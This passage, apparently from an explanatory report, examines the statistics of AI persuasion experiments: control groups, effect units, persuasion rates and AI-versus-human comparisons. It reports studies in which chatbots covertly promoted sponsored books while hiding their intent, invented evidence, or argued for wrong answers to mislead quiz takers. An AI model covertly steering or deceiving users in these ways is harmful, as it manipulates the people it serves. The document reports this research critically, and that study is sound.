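In the persuasion condition, the model wrote descriptions of sponsored books that were 67 words longer on average, and it gave the alternatives warnings or flat one-line summaries. Sponsored choices were most strongly associated with this treatment of the alternatives. A shop could do much the same without a conversation, by putting glowing descriptions of some books and dull ones of the rest on an ordinary search page. Until someone tests this simpler method, nobody can say how much of the 34 points depends on talking to an AI.

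When the researchers offered participants $1 instead of the book they had chosen, between 61% and 70% took the dollar, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. The share did not differ significantly between conditions. Salvi and colleagues see this as a sign that persuasion created genuine conviction, because persuaded participants kept their books as often as others did. But it is at least as plausible that most participants cared little which book they got, and people are easier to steer when they have no strong preference.

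A second round of the experiment tested whether disclosure protects people. With a warning and a "Sponsored" label, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book. When the model had instructions to hide its intent, 40.7% did. The researchers ran these conditions about two weeks after the first three, so comparisons between the rounds are not randomised. The label reduced sponsored choices by an estimated 5.7 points, with an interval from a 15.2-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The label clearly did not neutralise the persuasion, but it may have reduced it substantially or not at all.

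### Why 54 wins in 100 are not evidence of an advantage

Differences between an AI and a simpler method are often much smaller than 34 points and can easily arise by chance in small samples. Suppose a shop wants to know whether an AI sells better than a fixed script. It shows 100 customers two equally attractive products, randomly assigning one to be promoted by the AI and the other by the script. Fifty-four customers choose the AI's product.

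If the two promoters were equally good, each customer would be like a coin toss. The probability of exactly k wins would be C(100, k) / 2¹⁰⁰, where C(100, k) is the number of ways to pick k customers out of 100. Adding these probabilities from k = 54 to k = 100 gives 0.24, so an AI with no advantage would win at least 54 times in about one experiment out of four. The AI would need 59 wins for the probability of doing at least that well by chance to fall below the customary 5%, or 61 if the shop also wanted to allow for the script being better.

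The 54 wins also don't show that the two are equal. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 64%, which is too wide to show whether they differ, as in the bus experiment with 50 people in each group.

The same calculation applies to the sponsored books. Under Search–Placement, 90 of 402 people chose one, compared with about 80 expected by chance. Counting deviations in both directions, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large about 24% of the time. Under Chat–Placement, 108 of 403 people chose one, which is very unlikely to be luck. The two rates differ by 4.4 points, which is not significant, so these results do not show that the chatbot display worked better than the search page, even though only the chatbot result differs significantly from chance.

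The calculation also assumes that the choices are independent, which holds when every person chooses once. In the two-square game, 157 people made 15,700 choices, but someone who has settled on the left square will keep choosing it. Dezfouli and colleagues rightly based their test on one average per player. Treating every click as a separate coin toss would have made the margin of error look less than a third of its real size, again assuming that their players varied as much as those who faced RaCaS.

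## Control groups in studies of changed opinions

Opinions have no chance rate like the 50% in the two-square game. If a resident rates free buses at 40 out of 100, researchers cannot calculate how the same person would have rated them ten minutes later without hearing any arguments, and can only estimate it from a control group.

As in the bus experiment, crediting the AI with the whole change between people's first and second answers can exaggerate its effect. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), people who received replies from an AI bot moved 0.35 points towards the facts on the researchers' belief scale, but the control group moved 0.1 points in the same direction. The bot's effect was therefore 0.25 points, and the full 0.35-point change overstates it by 40%.

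### Why opinions change without persuasion

One reason is regression to the mean. A survey answer is partly noise, such as a passing mood or a careless movement of the slider. People who give an unusually low rating include many whose noise happened to point downwards, and their next rating will tend to be closer to the average. If answers are equally spread out both times, the expected second rating is roughly

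expected second rating = m + r × (first rating − m)

where m is the average of the whole population and r is the correlation between the two ratings.

Suppose the bus researchers recruit only opponents, whose first ratings average 20 when the city's average is 50. If the correlation r between first and second ratings is 0.8, their expected second rating is 50 + 0.8 × (20 − 50) = 26, so their support for free buses appears to rise by 6 points even though they talked to no one. This false gain is smaller when opinions are steadier. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with spoken conversations, the control group recorded their views twice without any AI and the correlation was 0.94, which would reduce the false gain in the bus example to 1.8 points.

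Studies that recruit people for their extreme views, such as belief in a conspiracy theory, are the most prone to regression to the mean. A control group recruited in the same way should drift by the same amount, so subtracting its change from the treatment group's removes this error, along with any effect of answering the same questions twice.

### What different control groups isolate

Comparing a treatment group with a control group removes only the influences that both groups share, so the choice of control determines what the treatment effect means.

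| What the control group gets | What a difference between the groups indicates |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Contact of some kind had an effect |
| A neutral text or video | The persuasive material mattered, though its format may have too |
| An AI chat on an unrelated topic | What the AI wrote about the issue mattered |
| A static message making the same case | Conversation added something |
| A balanced AI conversation on the issue | Taking a side added something |
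| A web search or an existing leaflet | AI added something to what people could use anyway |

The early experiments on political messages gave the control group a neutral text. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three of them, run in late 2022 with 4,829 participants. Messages written by a language model raised support for policies such as a carbon tax and an assault weapons ban by a few points out of 100, compared with the neutral text. Both groups read a text, so the difference came from the content.

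That match disappears when the treatment is a conversation. In part of *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), control participants watched an unrelated video or browsed a blank page while others chatted with an AI for up to 500 seconds. The difference between the groups therefore includes any effect of chatting with an AI, whatever the topic. That effect is probably small for a question about the minimum wage, but it could matter for other subjects. Half of the 12 topics in *DeliberationBench* (2026) concerned people's interactions with chatbots, and a pleasant chat about anything might change someone's views on those topics. The researchers therefore had the control group chat with the AI about travel.

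Velez and colleagues matched their groups even more closely, since only the covert instruction differed.

### A study of 19 models and 707 issues

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used the unrelated chat. They ran three experiments in the UK with 19 language models, 707 political issues and 76,977 participants. Some people took part in more than one experiment, so there were 42,357 individuals.

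Participants rated an issue on three 0–100 scales, talked for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the issue again. Most of the control group chatted with a model about a subject such as dogs, phones or working from home, but some in the first experiment read a non-political text instead. The control group also rated a political issue before and after, so subtracting their change from the persuasion group's removes the effect of answering twice and most of the effect of simply chatting with an AI.

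The average persuasive conversation moved opinion by 9.4 percentage points. The smallest model managed about 1 point and the most persuasive version of GPT-4o about 12. The researchers also measured how much various changes to the persuader added:

| Change to the persuader | Extra effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size as the older one | 3.5 |
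| A second model that picks the most promising of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, rather than just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

Personalisation had a surprisingly small effect, given that fears about political AI often centre on messages tailored to each voter. The models received people's starting opinions and reasons, and in the later experiments also details such as age, education and party. The gain from personalisation was statistically significant but did not exceed 1 point with any method.

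The study's highest estimate, 15.9 points, is for the most persuasive combinations of these options. Among people who initially disagreed, it was 26.1 points. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict from the randomised settings which conversations would be most persuasive, then calculated the effect in the top 500. They did not separately test a single system with every advantage. Each prediction was based on data from other conversations, which guards against selecting conversations for their lucky results. The 15.9 points are a reasonable estimate of what a determined campaigner could have achieved under survey conditions, but a typical conversation in the study had little more than half that effect.

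The figure for opponents is higher partly because they have more room to move towards the target. Even the average conversation shifted them by 15.2 points. Regression to the mean should not inflate these numbers if the baseline is the change among opponents in the control group.

The most persuasive conversations were also less accurate. The researchers had an AI model with web access check 466,769 factual claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. In the top 500 conversations, the models made an average of 22.5 claims per conversation and 30% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% in the average conversation. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

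Inaccuracy may be a by-product of making many claims rather than a cause of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent evidence, and it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use real evidence. But this was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

The evidence linking facts to persuasion is also weaker than the evidence for the treatment effects. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) explains that random assignment identifies the effect of assigning people to a type of conversation, but people help shape what the conversation contains. A therapist and an internet troll assigned to the same rude chatbot would have very different exchanges with it. Hackenburg and colleagues partly avoided this problem by comparing randomly assigned instructions instead of individual chats. But an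 instruction to use more facts may also change the length and tone of the replies.

### How much conversation adds to a short text

In two of the experiments, some participants read a 200-word persuasive message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 instead of having a conversation. All the effects below are relative to the control group.

| Model | Message, in percentage points | Conversation, in percentage points | Message as a share of conversation |
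|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.1 | 8.8 | 69% |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.9 | 10.5 | 66% |

Hackenburg and colleagues report that conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5. The message's share of the conversation's effect is 1 divided by 1 plus the advantage, which gives 1 / 1.41 = 0.71 for GPT-4o and 1 / 1.52 = 0.66 for GPT-4.5. (The 41% looks slightly low, since the effects in the paper imply 45% to 48%, but the share hardly changes.) A short text therefore produces about two thirds of the conversation's effect. Most people can read 200 words in about a minute, and a campaign can send them to voters who would never agree to a nine-minute political discussion with a chatbot.

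The remaining third may not be due to conversation itself, because the conversations also took longer and could include more arguments. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a study of how AI affects people's priorities in dilemmas, used a tighter control, a single fixed reply that a model put together from material that overlapped with the conversations. The reply appeared in the same chat window, without a box for typing.

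A medical trial shows how much the choice of control can change a result. In *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 915 Americans who had never been screened for bowel cancer to read an unrelated short story, an expert-written leaflet or a single AI message, or to talk with a chatbot. Everyone had to spend at least three minutes on the material, and then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to take a stool test within a year.

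| Baseline for the chatbot | Chatbot's effect on intention, in points |
|---|---|
| Unrelated short story | 13.8 |
| Expert-written leaflet | 6.3 |
| Single AI message | 0.9 |

All three figures describe the same chatbot. The first could support a headline about persuasive AI, but the last suggests that the conversation contributed very little. The AI tailored its text to the reader's age and gender, while the leaflet was the same for everyone, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the text. For colonoscopy, a more demanding procedure, neither form of AI did better than the leaflet.

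The 0.9-point difference has a 90% confidence interval of about −3 to 5, so it does not show that the chatbot and the message were equally effective. The interval includes the advantage of roughly 3 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found for conversation. The two studies are therefore compatible, and the larger one gives the more precise estimate. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* also found no significant difference between the two formats, but it had only eight results for single messages and four for interactive formats, drawn from different studies.

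The two-thirds figure applies to text written to persuade, and a plain list of facts can persuade much less. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot argued against conspiracy theories within days of the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the assassination of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Compared with a chat on an unrelated topic, the debunking chat reduced people's belief in their own theories by 7.0 points after the first event and 7.5 after the second. Compared with a static list of the known facts, it reduced belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points, so the list achieved a fifth of the effect or less.

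The list was not tailored to each person's theory, which may explain the gap. It did better on a standard question about whether there had been a cover-up or conspiracy around the Trump shooting, where it had roughly half the chatbot's effect, so the benefit of conversation depended on the question.

### Balanced conversations as a baseline

Researchers can also have the control group discuss the same issue with an AI that takes no side. This isolates the effect of one-sided argument, but the resulting estimate leaves out any influence the balanced conversation has.

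*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports that 59% of participants who talked with a chatbot that always disagreed with them changed their opinion, compared with 31% of those who talked with a balanced one. The difference is 28 percentage points, but the study had only 83 people across three groups, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 53 points. Every group used a chatbot, so the study can't show how many of the 31% would have changed their minds without one.

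*The AI's Poker Face* included both a group with no AI and a group that talked to a balanced AI, which was not instructed to take a side. Compared with no AI, an AI arguing that things had not gone "far enough" on the issue moved opinion down by 0.96 points on the researchers' scale, and one arguing that they had gone "too far" moved it up by 0.38. The balanced AI also moved opinion down, by 0.37 points. With the balanced AI as the baseline, the first effect shrinks to 0.59 and the second grows to 0.75, so the "too far" AI appears more persuasive instead of less. An AI with a balanced prompt can still shift opinion, and researchers can detect that shift by including a group with no AI.

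### Leaflets and search engines

The most useful baseline for policy decisions is often whatever people would have used without the chatbot. In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,297 parents to no message, government leaflets or one of two chatbots promoting the HPV vaccine, which prevents several cancers. Compared with no message, the chatbots raised parents' intention to vaccinate by 0.48 and 0.33 standard deviations. The leaflets raised it by 0.53, so the study gave health authorities no reason to replace them with chatbots.

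This trial also shows how a good control group can become less comparable to the treatment group when participants drop out. About 19% of parents assigned to a chatbot never gave a final answer, compared with 10% of those who received no message. If the parents who dropped out of the chatbot group were the hardest to persuade, the chatbot would look more effective than it was. The conclusions held when the researchers adjusted for the missing answers, although such adjustments can only use what they knew about the parents who left.

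Web search is the natural baseline for political information. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked 1,147 people in the UK to research two of four political topics with either a chatbot or a search engine. Researching a topic moved people's private political views in a progressive direction, by 0.23 in the units of the researchers' statistical model. Using a chatbot instead of a search engine added only 0.02, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.16. Without the search group, the researchers could have truthfully reported that chatbots made people more progressive, and readers would not have known that search engines did the same.

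Knowledge also improved by similar amounts in the two groups. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, likewise found that people using ChatGPT learned more than people with no help, but not substantively more than people using Google. Luettgau and colleagues go slightly too far in treating their result as evidence that any difference is negligible. They defined negligible as between −0.05 and 0.05, but their interval for the difference in knowledge runs from −0.09 to 0.13. The whole interval would have to fit inside the negligible range to establish equivalence.

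In a further trial with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues found that telling GPT-4o to be persuasive or to flatter users' existing views did not make it change beliefs any more than giving it no such instruction. Different comparisons may explain why the *Science* study found large effects and this trial did not. The control group in this trial researched the same political topics with an ordinary chatbot, so they also received relevant information. The persuasive version also argued for a randomly chosen side, while the main analysis measured whether people came to believe true statements more and false ones less, so successful persuasion in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

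## Units in which effects are reported

Researchers can express the comparison between a treatment group and a control group in several units, some of which make the same result sound much larger than others do.

Suppose 40% of a control group support a new tram line, compared with 48% of the people who talked with a chatbot that argued for it. In the formulas below, p₀ is the control group's share (0.40) and p₁ is the chatbot group's (0.48).

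| Unit | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage-point difference | p₁ − p₀ | 8 points |
| Relative rise | (p₁ − p₀) / p₀ | 20% |
| Odds ratio | [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)] | 1.38 |
| Cohen's h | 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₀ | 0.16 |
| Persuasion rate | (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀) | 13% |
| People exposed per extra supporter | 1 / (p₁ − p₀) | 12.5 |

A press release could truthfully state that the chatbot raised support by a fifth or increased the odds of support by 38%, and a sceptic could just as truthfully state that more than 11 of every 12 conversations produced no extra supporter.

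The odds ratio is the easiest of these to misread. Many readers take "38% higher odds" to mean 38% more supporters. If support started at 40%, that reading would put it at 55%, when the correct figure is 48%. Cohen's h is a standardised measure of the difference between two shares. It gives a larger value to the same gap near 0% or 100%, where answers vary less and the gap is easier to detect.

The units also disagree about which of two results is larger. Each column below shows a rise of 8 percentage points.

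| Unit | 2% to 10% | 40% to 48% | 90% to 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative rise | 400% | 20% | 9% |
| Odds ratio | 5.4 | 1.4 | 5.4 |
| Cohen's h | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Persuasion rate | 8% | 13% | 80% |
| People exposed per extra supporter | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

Relative figures are most impressive when the behaviour is rare. *Persuasion*, a survey of field evidence (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009), describes a fundraising experiment in which 3.7% of people gave money after a letter that mentioned a small sum already raised, and 8.2% after one that mentioned a large sum. The larger sum more than doubled the share of donors, but it added only 4.5 donors per 100 letters.

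Comparing one effect with another as a percentage can hide the size of both. In the study of 707 political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling models to use facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than a basic instruction did, an increase from 8.3 to 10.6 points. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) puts the effect of AI conversations at 65% of that of human conversations, but gives neither effect in points. The AI conversations would have moved opinion by 6.5 points if the human ones moved it by 10, but by only 0.65 points if the human ones moved it by 1. The card gives the AI's effect a week later as "0.8%", without explaining what it is a percentage of.

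### The persuasion rate

DellaVigna and Kaplan introduced the persuasion rate in a 2007 study of Fox News. Its denominator includes only people who were not already on the target side, as with the sponsored books. In the tram example, 60 people in 100 were not yet in favour and the chatbot gained 8, so the persuasion rate is 8/60, or 13%.

Outside the laboratory, many people never see the message. The full formula corrects for this:

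persuasion rate = (y_T − y_C) / [(e_T − e_C) × (1 − y₀)]

Here y_T and y_C are the shares of the treatment and control groups who do what the persuader wants, and e_T and e_C are the shares who receive the message. The last term, y₀, is the share who would have done it without any message. Researchers often do not know y₀ and use y_C instead.

DellaVigna and Gentzkow give an example in which a mailing raises turnout by only 1 percentage point. If the mailing reached 10% of the treatment group, and 80% of people would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2), or 50%. This correction can also narrow the gap between real results. Access to Fox News raised the Republican vote share by 0.4 points, and access to an independent Russian channel raised the opposition's vote share by 2.2 points, but the persuasion rates are 11.6% and 10.2%.

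The result is a true share of people only under certain conditions. Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, define the persuasion rate as the probability that someone acts after receiving the message, given that they would not have acted without it. The formula matches this definition if the message reaches everyone in the treatment group and nobody in the control group, and if it doesn't stop anyone from acting who would have acted without it.

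To see why the last condition matters, suppose the tram chatbot won over 12 of the 60 people who were not in favour and put off 4 of the 40 who were. Support would still rise from 40% to 48%, and the formula would still give 13%, but the chatbot would have persuaded 20% of the people it could persuade. Likewise, "one person moved per 12.5 exposed" describes the net gain of 8 people in 100, although 16 in 100 would have changed their minds.

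When exposure is incomplete, the formula also mixes two groups. Dividing by e_T − e_C gives the effect among people who received the message because of their assignment, while 1 − y₀ describes the whole population. If the mailing in the example had raised turnout by 3 points, the formula would give 0.03 / (0.1 × 0.2), an impossible 150%. This could happen if the mailing mostly reached habitual non-voters, who would then be a larger share of its readers than of the population. Plausible figures can also be invalid. *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) gives an Italian voting example in which the usual formula yields 17.3%, which is not a valid persuasion rate for any meaningful group.

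Jun and Lee offer a safer figure that omits the exposure correction and divides the difference between the groups by 1 − y_C. For the original mailing, this gives 0.01 / 0.2, or 5%. If researchers assigned the mailing at random and it discouraged nobody from voting, the true rate for the whole population is at least 5%. Chatbot experiments largely avoid the exposure problem because nearly everyone assigned to a conversation has one, but the resulting rate applies only to people who agree to take part.

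### What a shift in points leaves out

A rise of 10 percentage points in a yes-or-no outcome means 10 more people in every 100. An average rise of 10 points on a 0–100 scale could mean that everyone moved by 10 points, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest didn't move.

The average also does not show how many people changed sides. If everyone moves from 45 to 55, the whole group crosses the midpoint, but if everyone moves from 20 to 30, nobody does.

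Coppock (2019) argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* that persuasive information moves people's views in the same direction and by about the same amount. If so, an average change of 10 points is more likely to reflect many small shifts than a few people switching sides. Researchers cannot confirm this from the average alone, but they can also report the share of each group that ends up on each side of the issue.

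Before three national elections, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned participants to talk with an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates. The reported effects are differences between the two groups, which are larger than the shift a single chatbot would have produced.

| Election | Difference in candidate preference, 0–100 scale | Difference in stated vote, in percentage points |
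|---|---|---|
| US, 2024 | 2.9 | 3.1 for Harris, 2.2 for Trump |
| Canada, 2025 | 10.0 | 8.4 for Carney, 9.8 for Poilievre |
| Poland, 2025 | 9.9 | 9.5 for Trzaskowski, 6.3 for Nawrocki |

The two measures give similar numbers here, but mathematically they can differ. In Poland, an average shift of about 10 points accompanied a 9.5-point gain for one candidate and a 6.3-point gain for the other.

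### Ceilings and initial opponents

Someone who starts at 95 on a 100-point scale can rise by only 5 points. This ceiling effect makes a persuader look weaker among people who already agree. Lin and colleagues also asked participants how likely they were to vote. Among Trump supporters who began below 100, ratings were 4.0 points higher with the pro-Trump chatbot than with the pro-Harris one. Among those who began at 100, the difference was 0.8 points. Their ratings could not rise, so this difference arose because ratings fell less with the pro-Trump chatbot. Harris supporters showed the same pattern, with differences of 5.2 and 0.5 points.

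For one part of their study, Hackenburg and colleagues chose ten issues with moderate public support to avoid ceiling and floor effects, but individual participants still started with different levels of support. The average effect was 9.4 points for all participants and 15.2 for opponents. If half the participants had been opponents, the other half would have moved by only 3.6 points on average. Opponents had more room to move, and they may also have heard fewer arguments for the other side.

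The figure for opponents is the right measure of how well an AI persuades people who disagree with a position, but it overstates what a campaign would achieve by talking to everyone. To estimate the effect on a whole population, a reader also needs to know what share of people are opponents and how far everyone else's views move.

The tram result involves the same choice of denominator. Reporting only the 13% persuasion rate makes the result sound stronger than reporting a gain of 8 people per 100, although both figures describe the same number of people won over by the chatbot.

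### What "81% higher odds" means

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) is the source of a widely reported odds ratio. The researchers matched 900 people in the US with a human or GPT-4 for ten-minute debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. They randomly assigned each participant a side to argue. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

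With the personal details, GPT-4 raised the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with their opponent by 81.2%, compared with a human who had no such details. The 95% confidence interval runs from 26.0% to 160.7%. Salvi and colleagues also state the result as a win rate. An increase of 81.2% is an odds ratio of 1.812, so:

win rate = odds ratio / (1 + odds ratio) = 1.812 / 2.812 = 64.4%

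The same calculation turns the ends of the interval into 55.8% and 72.3%. Two equally persuasive opponents would each win 50%, so the advantage could be modest or substantial.

The 64.4% win rate refers to pairs of participants, not to debates between GPT-4 and people. The statistical model compares participants who debated GPT-4 with similar participants who debated a human. GPT-4 wins a pair if its participant ends up closer to the opponent's side than the other participant does, and the pair is a tie if both give the same answer.

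The 64.4% leaves out ties, which can be common when there are only five possible answers. If 40 of 100 pairs were ties, GPT-4 would win about 39 and lose 21. If 80 were ties, it would win about 13 and lose 7. Either way, it would win about 64% of the untied pairs. Scimex's *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?*, a summary for journalists, reports that GPT-4 was more persuasive "64% of the time" and doesn't mention that ties were excluded.

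The conversion from an odds ratio to a win percentage is exact only when there are two possible answers. If people who debated a human had spread their final ratings evenly over all five options, an odds ratio of 1.812 would give GPT-4 about 49 wins, 31 losses and 20 ties in 100 pairs. That is 62% of the untied pairs, so "roughly six in ten" would be a safer description than 64.4%.

Salvi and colleagues also give the difference as 0.36 points on the five-point scale, or 9% of the scale's full range, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.60. In an earlier version with 820 participants, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), people who debated personalised GPT-4 moved 0.14 points towards its position on average, while people who debated a human moved 0.22 points away from their opponent's. More than half of GPT-4's advantage therefore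 came from participants moving away from their human opponents' positions.

The researchers suspect that people partly persuaded themselves by arguing for the side they had been given. GPT-4 may have had to overcome this tendency, in which case the average movement of 0.14 points understates its influence. The study cannot show whether this happened, because it had no group that skipped the debate. Even so, the headline of Dolan (2025), *Scientists demonstrate that “AI’s superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality”*, suggests a larger effect than 0.14 points.

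The result also supports fears about personalisation less strongly than it first appeared to. The 2025 paper reported that personalised GPT-4 significantly outperformed GPT-4 without personal details. In September 2026 the researchers published an *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. In the corrected estimate, personal details raised the odds by 48.7%, but the interval runs from −2.9% to 127.6%, so the difference is not statistically significant. The comparison between personalised GPT-4 and humans did not change.

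### Why standardised effects are hard to compare

Standardised effects let researchers combine studies that use different scales. For averages, the usual measure is Cohen's d:

d = (average of treatment group − average of control group) / standard deviation

Small samples slightly exaggerate d, so Hedges' g is d multiplied by about 1 − 3 / (4N − 9), where N is the total number of participants. This correction reduces d by 4% with 20 participants and makes almost no difference with 1,000. To compare an odds ratio with d, researchers often multiply the ratio's natural logarithm by √3/π, or about 0.55. This converts the odds ratio of 1.812 to a d of roughly 0.33, assuming that the opinions underlying the five answers follow a smooth, bell-shaped distribution.

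The main weakness of d is that it depends on how much the participants differ from one another. In the bus experiment, a 4-point effect and a standard deviation of 25 gave a d of 0.16. If the researchers had recruited only undecided residents, with a standard deviation of 10, the same 4-point effect would have given a d of 0.40.

Standard deviations also differ between real samples. In the US election experiment, participants who began one standard deviation apart in their preference for Harris or Trump ended about 41 points apart, compared with 33 points in Canada. If these gaps roughly match the standard deviations, a 5-point effect would be 0.12 standard deviations in the US and 0.15 in Canada.

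Standardised effects also depend on how researchers measure and analyse people's answers. Averaging answers to several questions cancels out some of the noise, which lowers the standard deviation and raises d. Some researchers divide by the standard deviation that remains after accounting for people's first answers. If first and second answers have a correlation of 0.8, this is √(1 − 0.8²), or 60%, of the original, and the 4-point bus effect becomes 0.27 instead of 0.16. A standardised effect is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers also report the raw difference and the standard deviation they used.

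The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested calling a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, as a fallback for researchers with no better basis for judging an effect's size. The labels don't depend on what is at stake. If voters' opinions follow a bell curve centred on the midpoint, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations moves about 4 in 100 voters across it. This is less than Cohen's "small" effect, but it would decide many elections if it reached every voter and lasted until polling day.

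### Better yardsticks

Comparing an effect with a known influence on the same outcome gives readers a much better sense of its size than a label such as "small". *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reports that a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, which it puts at roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The 3.9 points apply only to likely Trump voters, so the advertising effect should be measured in the same group.

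DellaVigna and Gentzkow give persuasion rates for voting itself from field experiments. In New Haven in 1998, door-to-door canvassing raised turnout from 44.8% to 47.2%, although canvassers reached only 27% of their assigned households. This implies a persuasion rate of 15.6% (about 16% from the rounded figures). The rate for postal reminders was only 1.0%.

The tram chatbot's 13% is higher than these figures, but it measures self-reported support, whereas DellaVigna and Gentzkow concentrated on behaviour in the field and largely left out self-reported attitudes. Turning out to vote takes more effort than telling a researcher that one supports a tram. An AI result is comparable with the canvassing figure only if it also measures whether people voted.

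Commercial influence can be measured in money. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe a study of supermarket purchases in which seeing one more television advertisement a week had the same effect on inexperienced buyers of a yogurt as a 10-cent price cut. A shop could measure a sales chatbot's effect in the same way, by working out what discount would have sold as many extra goods.

A campaign can often usefully compare the number of people it needs to win over with the number it can reach. At 12.5 conversations per extra supporter, gaining 10,000 supporters for the tram would take 125,000 conversations. The total would be higher if the people willing to talk to the chatbot were harder to persuade than those in the experiment, or if some of the new supporters changed their minds back before the vote.

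## Comparisons with human persuaders

To judge a claim that AI persuades better than humans, readers need to know which humans it competed against. If the researchers in the bus experiment added a human persuader, they could pay a student a flat fee to type a few lines in favour of free buses. They could also hire an experienced transport campaigner, give her a week to prepare and promise her £1,000 if she beats the chatbot. The chatbot might beat the student but lose to the campaigner. The result could also depend on who picks the topic, how long the conversation lasts, how much each side can write, and whether they type, talk by phone or meet in person.

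### Reddit commenters and unpaid writers

OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* reports a well-known comparison between AI models and people who did not know they were being compared. OpenAI collected posts from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, along with persuasive replies by other users, and had its models write their own replies to the posts. Human evaluators then read a post with either a human or an AI reply, and rated how persuasive the reply was from 1 to 5. OpenAI collected 3,000 ratings.

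OpenAI reported each model's result as a percentile, meaning the probability that a randomly chosen reply from the model gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen human reply. GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini all scored roughly 80% to 90%.

These percentiles rank how persuasive replies seemed, and they don't show that anyone changed their mind. The evaluators were not the people who had posted the opinions, and some may have agreed with a reply's position before reading it. Percentiles also don't measure the size of the gap between AI and human replies. If every human reply scored 3 and every AI reply scored 4, the AI would reach the 100th percentile with a lead of one point. OpenAI does not explain how it counts ties.

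The human baseline is also weak. Reddit users write for free, spend as little time on a reply as they like, and address one poster instead of a panel of raters.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, point out that human persuaders in earlier experiments typically earned nothing extra for succeeding. This gave them little reason to try hard and may have made AI look better than it was. One of their examples is the debate experiment that produced the "81% higher odds" figure. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, tested messages by GPT-4 against messages by human experts on 4,955 people, but neither side could respond to the reader's objections.

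### Crowd workers with a bonus at stake

Liu and colleagues (often cited as Schoenegger et al.) recruited 1,242 people online. Of these, 888 took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. A group of 180 took the quiz alone, and the rest chatted with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for.

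Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time and the answer a human persuader argued for 59.9% of the time, a difference of 7.6 percentage points (interval 4.7 to 10.6). A persuader with no influence would score about 50%, because the software picked at random which answer to assign. Claude therefore added about 17.5 points and the humans about 10.

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued for the wrong one. The human persuaders raised it by 7.8 points and lowered it by the same amount.

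Claude's lead over human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point per question, to roughly 4 points by the tenth. A three-question quiz would therefore have shown a larger lead. The lead probably shrank because people caught Claude misleading them. After a quiz taker had stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed Claude's advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. After similar episodes with human persuaders, quiz takers followed their advice almost as often as they otherwise did.

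The AI's advantage over human persuaders also depended on the model. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, quiz takers chose the answer the AI argued for 62.6% of the time, compared with 59.3% for human persuaders on the same kinds of question. That difference was not statistically significant, but DeepSeek had a significant advantage when it argued for wrong answers. The human figures came from the first experiment, so the comparison was not randomised.

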